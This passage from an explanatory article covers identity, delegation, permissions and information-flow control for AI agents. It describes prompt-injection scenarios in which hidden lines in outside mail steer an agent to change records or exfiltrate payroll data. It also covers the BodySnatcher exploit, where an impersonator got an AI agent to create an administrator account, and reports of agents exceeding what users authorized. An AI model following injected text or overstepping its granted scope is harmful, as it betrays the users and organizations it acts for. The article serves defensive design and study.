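This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for such statements. Each line is a claim. The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorization server, and the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The subject (`sub`) is Alice. The scope allows updates to records, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The actor claim (`act`) identifies the agent using Alice's authority. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't replace Alice's name with the finance director's without invalidating the signature.

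RFC 8693 also permits a token without the `act` line, an arrangement called impersonation. The token then identifies only Alice to the database, much as if the assistant had logged in with her password, although a stolen token would expire sooner and allow less than the password would. A company that uses token exchange therefore still needs to check whether its server includes the `act` line in the tokens it issues, and whether the database logs the actor.

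Now suppose the assistant passes the question about late delivery to a second agent that specializes in contracts. The contract reader sends the authorization server the token it received from the assistant, along with proof of its own identity, and gets this in return:

```json
{
  "iss": "pump-company-sign-in",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "documents.read",
  "exp": 1771927500,
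  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the current request, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that handed over the work. Alice remains the subject throughout. Each further handover adds another layer, and an authorization server can narrow the authority each time.

The document store can log the whole chain, but RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The company might want to refuse contracts to any chain that includes an agent exposed to outside mail, but a service that follows the standard cannot refuse a request because such an agent appears in a nested entry.

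The document store also verifies only the authorization server's signature and trusts that server to have recorded the chain correctly. This is reasonable within one company, but if the contract reader belonged to a law firm with its own authorization server, the store would have to decide whether to trust the firm's record of who requested what. South argues that a service at the end of a chain should be able to cryptographically verify every step back to the user, and considers this much harder when the chain crosses organizations.

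### Proving which program is asking

Both sample tokens depend on the authorization server knowing that the program calling itself `assistant-7` really is `assistant-7`. Often the server's only evidence is a fixed secret, such as an API key, which is in effect a password for software. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it. They add that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

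SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, replaces the stored secret with a check on the running program, or "workload." SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, runs a component on each of the company's machines. When the assistant starts up and requests an identity, this component gets details about it from the operating system, such as which user account it runs under or which software package it started from. If the details match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE gives the assistant a private key and a certificate containing its name. The certificate expires soon, often after an hour, and SPIRE replaces it automatically. The assistant can use the certificate to identify itself to the authorization server.

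Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If the assistant's token ends up in a log file, anyone who can read the file can use the token until it expires. Two OAuth extensions prevent this by tying a token to a cryptographic key that never leaves its holder.

Two OAuth extensions make a token useless to a thief who copies only the token. With the first, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the assistant creates a private and a public key and signs its request for a token with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every later request, the assistant signs a short new message that includes the address it is calling, and the service checks that the signature comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token. The second extension uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present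 certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate, and the service compares it with the certificate at the other end of the connection.

Binding proves that the program using a token holds the same key as the program that requested it, but not which program that was. A thief who steals the fixed secret that the assistant uses to identify itself can create a new pair of keys, request a token in the assistant's name and receive one bound to the thief's own key. Every later check will succeed. With SPIFFE, the thief would have to run a program that SPIRE wrongly identifies as the assistant. This is harder, but someone with full control of the machine could do it. If a careless registration entry matches every program that runs under a certain user account, all of them can obtain the assistant's identity.

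SPIFFE also works only where the company controls the machines. South points out that an agent often has to prove its identity to an outside service that cannot inspect the infrastructure where the agent runs. South would like agent identities to include the model and its version, so that services could treat riskier models more strictly.

None of this stops the line hidden in Norland's mail, because a successful injection works through the real assistant.

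### One sign-in for all the connectors

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server issues the tokens for every service, but many of a company's services belong to vendors that run their own authorization servers. Suppose Alice's company wants to connect the assistant to one such vendor's parcel-tracking service. Under MCP's standard rules, Alice and each of her colleagues would have to approve the connection separately, and again for every further service. When someone left, an administrator would have to find and cancel each of that person's approvals. An employee could also connect a personal account by mistake, and company data would flow into it.

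Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that an MCP extension of that name, designed to solve these problems, was stable. It puts the decision with the company's identity provider, the service where employees sign in once for all their work applications. The usual name for that arrangement is single sign-on. The extension relies on a draft OAuth standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, which defines a signed statement called an ID-JAG, after the initials of the title. For Alice, it works like this:

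1. She signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, and keeps it.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the tracking service on her behalf. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on her role, the groups she belongs to and the conditions of her sign-in.
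3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG. This identifies Alice, the assistant's client ID, the access granted and the one authorization server that may accept it.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the tracking vendor's authorization server. That server checks the signature, confirms that the ID-JAG is meant for it and that the program presenting it is the one it identifies, and then issues an access token.
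5. The connector uses the access token as usual.

Alice sees one sign-in page and no separate consent screens. The vendor keeps some control because its authorization server applies its own policy in the fourth step and can grant less access than the ID-JAG allows or refuse the request. In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours.

The ID-JAG can optionally be bound to a key with DPoP. Parecki and colleagues warn that an identity provider might ignore the assistant's proof and return an unbound ID-JAG without an error, so the assistant should check that the ID-JAG it receives is bound.

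The ID-JAG draft leaves part of the identity problem open. An ID-JAG may contain an `act` claim, but the draft has no rules for checking an agent's own token or for deciding when to include the claim. Its example of an AI agent includes the user and the client ID but no `act` claim. According to the draft, a client's identity is no substitute for the actor's, and a future extension will have to stop a program from combining a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token to claim more authority than that agent should have. Until then, two companies can both follow the draft and still disagree about whether the vendor's log should show which agent acted.

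Central revocation is one of the main attractions. If Alice leaves, an administrator disables her at the identity provider, which then stops issuing the assistant new ID-JAGs for her. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation, this takes effect immediately in every client. That is true of new connections, but an access token the vendor has already issued may work until it expires, unless the vendor cancels it sooner.

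The identity provider also takes no part in what happens after the connection. It has determined that the assistant may use the tracking service for Alice. If the token allows updates, the assistant can then redirect one parcel or every parcel without either request reaching the identity provider. One reader commented below NIST's post that an agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to its goal, and that the company can lose track of whether the agent is doing what someone authorized even when every identity and authorization is valid. The connector, the vendor and any other enforcement points the company has put in between still have to check each action.

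Without the consent screens, Alice can no longer notice that a connection looks wrong before approving it, and an administrator's mistake in the policy applies to everyone at once. Yet the screens may have offered little protection. Tabata and Obuchi (2026) observe in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* that constant prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them. An administrator who decides once for the whole company probably has more time and better information than Alice does in the middle of a task.

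Adoption was still early in 2026. The extension works only if the identity provider, the AI application and the vendor's authorization server all support it. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Among AI applications, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported it, as did seven services, including Asana, Figma and Linear. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, had only experimental support in September, and its developers advised against using it in production. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has proposed a public test of whether different products work together, which would include this extension among its protocols.

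A vendor that receives an ID-JAG must also work out which of its existing accounts belongs to Alice. The documentation recommends using the stable identifier in the subject claim and falling back on her email address only for accounts older than the new arrangement. Unlike an address that the requester types in, this one is acceptable evidence because the identity provider has signed the statement that contains it.

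### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run help desks and other internal processes. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack, so employees can order a laptop without opening ServiceNow. When a message arrives, ServiceNow has to identify the program that sent it and the employee making the request. It used a stored secret to identify the program and a procedure called account linking to identify the employee.

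In 2025 ServiceNow added new channels so that outside programs could also reach its AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks on these channels were badly designed. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could pass as a trusted program at any organization where the channels were active. Account linking then required only an email address. A person with no account could give an administrator's address, and ServiceNow would treat everything that followed as coming from the administrator. This bypassed the organization's own sign-in page, including its passwords and second factors.

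AppOmni named the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, BodySnatcher. The false identity alone was of limited use, because the chatbot could only follow fixed procedures and sent its replies to an address the attacker did not control. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. An example agent that ServiceNow supplied could create records in any database table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. Costello showed that an outsider could use it to create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation, but it accepted the answer from the same unverified person who had made the request.

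The agent followed the instructions of someone it had good reason to treat as an administrator, and the permission check succeeded because administrators may create accounts. No prompt injection was involved, so better resistance to malicious text would have made no difference.

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow changed the credentials, removed the example agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run their own copies had to install an update. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

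AppOmni considers the changes a fix for this one case only, since customers can set up their own channels with the same weakness. It mainly recommends requiring a second factor whenever a channel links an outside person to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation even after the secret leaked. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. It also recommends reviewing new agents before deployment and disabling unused ones, because an active agent was reachable even if nobody had connected it to a channel. Each customer also needs its own secret, so that one leak does not give access to other customers' systems.

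### Whether existing OAuth practice is enough

Sharing one secret among thousands of customers is a security mistake that predates AI agents. Much of the debate about agent identity is over whether the important failures are old mistakes like this one, or whether agents need something OAuth wasn't designed to provide.

NIST took up agent identity in February 2026 through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to the person who approves what it does. They proposed starting from existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and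 MCP. They also listed SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many services, which could be used for agents' accounts too.

The first stage would cover only agents that an organization can see and control, such as Alice's assistant. It would not cover an agent that Norland sent to negotiate a delivery date, because the paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

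The comment period on these questions closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. One of them, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), came from SpruceID, which builds digital identity wallets and believes such systems can be adapted for agents. Many of those in the debate sell something that would benefit from a particular answer.

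Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the responses for their blog post arguing for existing standards. They think most early deployments are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords, using keys that never expire and granting far too much access. Companies can already use OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP to issue short-lived tokens that work for one service and one purpose, and Fisher and Galluzzo think they should do so before waiting for anything new. They accept that the standards have to develop further, and mention work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents. They are less confident about consumers, whose banks and shops may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

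South agrees that today's OAuth methods provide robust security in the simple case, where one agent uses several tools inside one company while the user waits. Gaps appear when an agent keeps working for hours after the user has gone, hands tasks to other agents, or reaches services in another organization. The original OAuth exchange connects one application to one service for one user, and each further connection requires an arrangement that the standard does not define.

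In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh goes further, arguing that an agent inherits every weakness of the organization that runs it, including its administrators and the way it manages keys. When agents from several organizations work together, those weaknesses accumulate, and a service at the end of the chain cannot examine them. Hushmesh concludes that agents need a new foundation in which such dependencies can be verified cryptographically, and it has been working on one for several years. Another commenter objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, which is true of any identity system, including a new one.

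The ID-JAG draft supports the critics on the narrower point about hops. It forbids reusing an ID-JAG at a second authorization server, so every further hop needs either a new one from an identity provider that the next service trusts or some other mechanism. Because of this restriction and the missing rules for the `act` claim, there is no agreed way to prove who started a chain of agents across several companies and who took part in it.

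BodySnatcher, on the other hand, supports Fisher and Galluzzo, because it happened at a single service and decades-old practices would have prevented it. Similarly, Alice's company can already give the assistant its own identity, tie its tokens to a key and put both names in its logs, and it would gain little by waiting for someone to solve the problem of longer chains. If Norland's agent ever asks for access, the company can treat it as Norland, an outside principal with its own account and very few permissions, and ignore any claim the agent makes about whom it represents.

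The NCCoE has not yet built its demonstration. Galluzzo still described the project as planned in the program for a conference session on 10 November 2026. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has published a summary of the comments, opened an online collection of resources, and now accepts feedback at any time. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The project should eventually produce a practice guide based on systems that the center builds in its own laboratories.

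## Permissions: what an agent may do

When a request names both Alice and the assistant, the customer database can check what each of them may do. Both lists are much longer than the castings job requires. Alice may edit hundreds of records, and the assistant may change delivery dates for anyone who uses it. An agent's effective authority should therefore be the overlap of three sets:

effective authority = what Alice may do ∩ what the assistant may do ∩ what the task needs

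The sign ∩ stands for intersection, so an action counts only if it belongs to all three sets. For the castings request, the comparison could look like this:

| Action | Alice may | Assistant may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Norland's latest email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read Norland's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Change the date in this customer's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
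| Change the date in another customer's record | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Read an email from Alice's doctor | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Delete the customer | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Read a confidential annex to the contract | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The assistant is allowed to read the annex because it also works for the company's lawyers. If the late-delivery terms are in the annex, it has to tell Alice that it can't finish the job.

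Administrators can fill in the first two columns in advance, but the third can be filled in only after Alice has typed her request. Without the third column, the other customer's record and the doctor's email would both be exposed to a hidden instruction in Norland's mail. In 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, using internet access that their testers had granted for downloading tools.

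### Roles, attributes and capability tokens

Companies mostly group permissions into roles by job. When Alice becomes an account manager, for example, she gets all the permissions account managers have. Roles are easy to review, but they don't change from one request to the next.

An attribute rule allows or denies each request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, the database could let the assistant change a date only if Alice manages that customer and the new date is within three weeks of the old one. This matches the permission more closely to the task, provided someone has identified the right facts beforehand.

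*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fixed rules with judgment by a separate reasoning engine. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask for a summary of the same financial report. The manager gets the figures, and the analyst gets an overview without figures or client names. A rule that can only allow or deny a request couldn't give the analyst a partial answer. But part of the engine would be a neural network that interprets language, so an attacker could try to manipulate it with misleading text. Li and colleagues have not built the engine.

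A capability token is sent with a request and specifies what its holder may do, so the service can check it without a list of users. Two designs, macaroons and Biscuit, also support attenuation, which means any holder can narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, but nobody can widen them again.

Macaroons use a chain of HMAC tags to let a holder add restrictions to a token but not remove earlier ones. HMAC is a function that computes a short tag from a key and a piece of text. Nobody can produce the tag without the key or recover the key from the tag. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the first tag, t₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier). To add a restriction c₁, the holder computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁) and passes on the token with t₁ but without t₀. The next holder can add c₂ in the same way but can't remove c₁, because that would require t₀, which that holder has never seen. The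 service has K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the last tag matches. It then requires every restriction to hold.

If Alice's assistant hands the question about late delivery to the contract reader, which in turn asks a translation agent for help, two hops could narrow her grant as follows:

| Holder | Restrictions at this step | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Mail, documents and delivery dates; until 5 p.m. | Most of its ordinary work for Alice |
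| Contract reader | Documents only; Norland only; ten minutes | Read any Norland document Alice may read |
| Translator | One contract; two minutes | Read that contract |

An attacker who takes over the translator gets access to one contract for two minutes. The attacker can't widen that access by adding a line that says "all suppliers", because the earlier restriction to Norland still applies. Token exchange can also narrow authority, but an agent has to request a new token from the authorization server at each hop.

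### Limiting a compromised sub-agent

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026) applies a strict standard to this kind of delegation by asking whether an agent could exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker wrote everything the model outputs. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product built on the same principles.

They consider four threats. The first is the confused deputy. An attacker may also steal a token and replay it from somewhere else. Injected text may lead an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require. And a compromised sub-agent may hold far more authority than its part of the job needs. From these they derive eight requirements:

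1. Every delegation traces back, cryptographically, to a person's grant.
2. Each hop can only narrow authority.
3. A token works only for the program that received it.
4. Tokens expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
6. Revocation promptly reaches the enforcement points.
7. A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to its chain of delegation.
8. Components outside the model make every authorization decision.

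The last requirement calls for enforcement points outside the model, and the other seven depend on it.

Dantuluri and Sundi checked three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorization rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of the other two and read the MCP specification. By default, the toolkits met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four threats. MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived tokens. It partly resisted token theft because each token is valid for only one server, but it had no way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to another.

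The finding about the toolkits concerns their defaults. None of them is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add the checks. The MCP ratings depend on interpretation, and two tables in the paper rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and logging.

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker to meet all eight requirements. It is about 160 lines of Python and sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and whether its restrictions allow the action. These checks take about 2.6 millionths of a second. The broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen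 token still worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity, as the design assumes.

They tested how far a compromised sub-agent could reach by generating 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. When agents passed on one broad token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5 combinations.

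Both numbers follow from the setup, in which the sub-agent could reach exactly what the scenario delegated to it and the random sub-tasks averaged 1.5 actions. With ten times as many resources, the same broker would have looked ten times better. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices, and emphasize that the sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the size of the company's systems. That property is valuable, but any correctly enforced narrow grant has it. The experiment doesn't test whether anybody can describe real work so narrowly. It used no language model, and the code is not public.

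### Misuse inside the granted scope

Dantuluri and Sundi claim to block confused deputies, a threat they define as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." However, their security goal is only that a hijacked agent cannot go beyond what someone delegated to it, which still allows a great deal of unintended use.

If the hidden line in Norland's mail makes the model request price lists, the broker refuses because the castings job doesn't include them. If the line instead makes the model enter 14 May as the delivery date, the broker allows the change and logs it accurately, because the token is valid, the program and record are the right ones, and the change is permitted. The broker can't check why the model made the request, so it can stop a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the grant.

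Capabilities solve the problem for Hardy's compiler. The user would pass a capability for the debugging file along with the request, and the compiler would use that capability, instead of its own license, to write the output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. This works because the compiler's programmer knows which authority belongs to which job. A language model has no dependable way to apply Alice's authority only to her sentence and not to Norland's.

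Even without an attacker, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone asked, as software practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

### Describing resources finely enough

Granting an agent narrow permissions also requires a way to specify them. A calendar service may offer an agent only the whole calendar or none of it, even when the task concerns one week in June. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built a system for defining narrower permissions and enforcing them on both tool calls and web pages.

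Each application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months, which contain days. A permission combines an action with a place in the tree and covers everything below that place, so permission to read June 2026 includes every day in that month. The application also supplies a function that takes a tool call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs.

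AC4A intercepts the agent's call and compares the permissions it needs with those the user has granted. It subtracts each grant for the same action from the permissions needed and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, an agent may ask to read June and July in a calendar when the user has only let it read June and create events in July. Subtracting the first grant still leaves permission to read July. The second grant doesn't count because creating is a different action, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission to read July is missing.

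For a browser agent, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of each page to resources and actions. AC4A hides any part the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page, and checks again whenever the page or the permissions change. Any part missing from the file stays visible to the agent.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent started with no permissions and could not read the calendar for June until the user allowed it. It still could not read July or add an event on 29 June, because the grant covered only reading June. Later the agent could search for flights, but it could book flight DL 1847 only after the user granted that booking. It needed another grant to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for tool calls and for the browser. The researchers triggered the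 forbidden requests themselves, and they report no rates for attacks stopped or tasks completed.

The AC4A paper describes the hand-written mappings as the main practical limitation. If a mapping function returns only January for a call that also reads February, AC4A will let an agent with access only to January read both months. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to change one event on a date could later delete another event on the same date. AC4A can't directly express a condition such as "checkout under 200 dollars". For Alice, it could limit the assistant to the date field of one record, but the three-week limit would need a separate check.

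### Working out permissions from a request

Someone still has to choose the permissions, and Alice won't select branches of a resource tree every time she wants a date changed. A program could infer the permissions from her request, but everyday requests leave out too much detail. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the user asked for a comment on issue 745 "that we're done". The request doesn't make clear whether the agent should also close the issue, so a policy inferred from it could block an action the user expected or allow one the user didn't want.

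The user next asks for a summary of the same issue. While reading issue 745, the agent may find that it depends on another issue and that a good summary would cover both. A policy inferred from the request alone blocks the agent from reading the second issue. A program that also reads the issue page can add the second issue to the policy, but then outsiders' text can influence the permissions, as Norland's mail could when Alice asked for an apology to the customer. Christodorescu and colleagues see a need for policy languages precise enough for software to work out how each addition changes the agent's overall privileges.

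Sharma and Grossman describe Conseca, a system that accepts the first of these errors to avoid the second. One model writes the policy using only trusted information, and ordinary software enforces it. AC4A can also have a model propose permissions for the user to confirm. Its "YOLO" mode grants them without asking, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure.

A test of Claude Code's auto mode gives some evidence of how often a model misjudges what a user authorized. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that tools return, where injections usually arrive, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases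 in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorized, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Its rules do call for caution with vague requests. If someone says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job might belong to a colleague.

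Users could also write standing rules themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, and a second reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

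People with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. The standing-rules group had set 81% of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, and its difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

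Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read their recent bank transactions. Nobody had asked for the call, though many people would welcome it.

### Human approval as a permission

An approval prompt lets the user grant permission when the agent is about to act. One click may cover a single action or, if the user chooses "always allow", every later action of the same kind.

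In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and, in May and June 2026, tested five commercial agents. They looked for low effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, but no proposal fully combined all three. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to leave decisions to a model that users had little control over. ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode, working in a remote browser, could use Gmail without asking. Claude had a "Needs approval" setting but still created an email draft without approval.

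Frequent prompts wear people down, an effect known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which gives stronger evidence. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

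The testers had none of their own work at stake, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a company shouldn't count on a tired employee to catch a bad command. The classifier, which is also a model, missed 11% of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

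Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and many users have written rules that allow any Python command, which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and gaps in human review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 a prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever is in the script.

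### What a prompt has to show

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much better people decide when they see more. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

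| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into report.csv and ask to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. The fourth kind of prompt quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. They also want prompts to show the exact action that will run, as recorded by software outside the model, and to link each claim to evidence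 that the reviewer can open.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing those facts may have helped further, but the statistical analysis was also compatible with no difference. Far fewer than half of the requests real users see are unsafe, so their attention would probably slip more than the volunteers' did.

At 33 seconds each, answering 100 good prompts a day would take Alice 55 minutes. Her company could avoid most of them by allowing the actions that the task plainly needs and refusing those that the assistant should never take, such as deleting a customer. It could save the prompts for actions like sending the customer an apology. The orchestrator should build that prompt from the message itself, including its recipient, full text and attachments, because a hijacked model could describe the message falsely. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether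 the user could undo the action. For example, Alice can correct a delivery date but can't recall a letter that a customer has read.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, even the best prompt was no better than the plain log at helping reviewers catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either. A permission check on the final step would also let report.csv through, because the auditor is an approved recipient. The researchers had more success with software that recorded the source files of each new file. It blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't trace. With one agent, the software reduced attack runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

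## Information flow: what untrusted text may influence

The software could block report.csv because it had recorded where the file's contents came from, a record that an ordinary permission check doesn't have. Suppose Dana, who works in HR at Alice's company, uses the same assistant. Tarn, a temp agency, has emailed her an invoice. Dana asks the assistant to compare the hours on the invoice with those in the payroll file, which only HR may read, and to email both figures to Emil, the head of HR.

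Tarn's mail contains a hidden instruction for the model to send the payroll file to an outside address. Dana is allowed to read payroll data and send mail, the assistant is allowed to do both for her, and the task needs both. A list of approved recipients might stop this message, but HR has to write to outsiders every day. The message is wrong because a stranger's text caused it and the recipient has no right to read the contents. Information-flow control checks for both problems.

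### Two labels on every value

Under information-flow control, each piece of data has labels that software carries along as programs use the data. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across requests, traces the two main kinds of label to classic security models. Bell–LaPadula prevents sensitive data from reaching unauthorized destinations, and Biba prevents untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

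Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both to agents. An integrity label records who could have written a value, which in the simplest version means just "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label records who may read it. If a program or model makes a value z from x and y, the labels combine like this:

integrity(z) = the lower of integrity(x) and integrity(y)

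readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For Dana's request, the labels could be:

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Tarn's mail | Untrusted | Tarn and Dana |
| Payroll file | Trusted | Dana, Emil and the rest of HR |
| Whatever the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | Dana |

The last row assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.

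An enforcement point then checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules. The "trusted action" rule allows a call if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. The "permitted flow" rule allows a message if every recipient may read its contents. A call that changes something important must satisfy the trusted-action rule. A call that sends data out can satisfy either rule, so Dana can still deliberately send a payroll figure to a pension fund.

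The hidden line's message fails both. The model had Tarn's mail in its prompt when it requested the message, and the outside address is not a permitted reader. The message to Emil also fails both. The model requested it with the same mail in its prompt, and Emil may not read the combined text because Tarn wrote only to Dana. The check therefore blocks Dana's own task along with the theft.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

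One way out is to keep Tarn's mail away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a model that has tools but never sees untrusted text and a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines this split with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planner, which is a language model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
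2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, with labels for the data's sources and permitted readers. The planner never sees the result.
3. When the program needs to extract something from text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another labelled variable.
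4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

For Dana, the planner might write:

```python
mail = newest_mail(sender="Tarn")
billed = ask_reader("Hours billed?", mail, int)
payroll = read_file("payroll")
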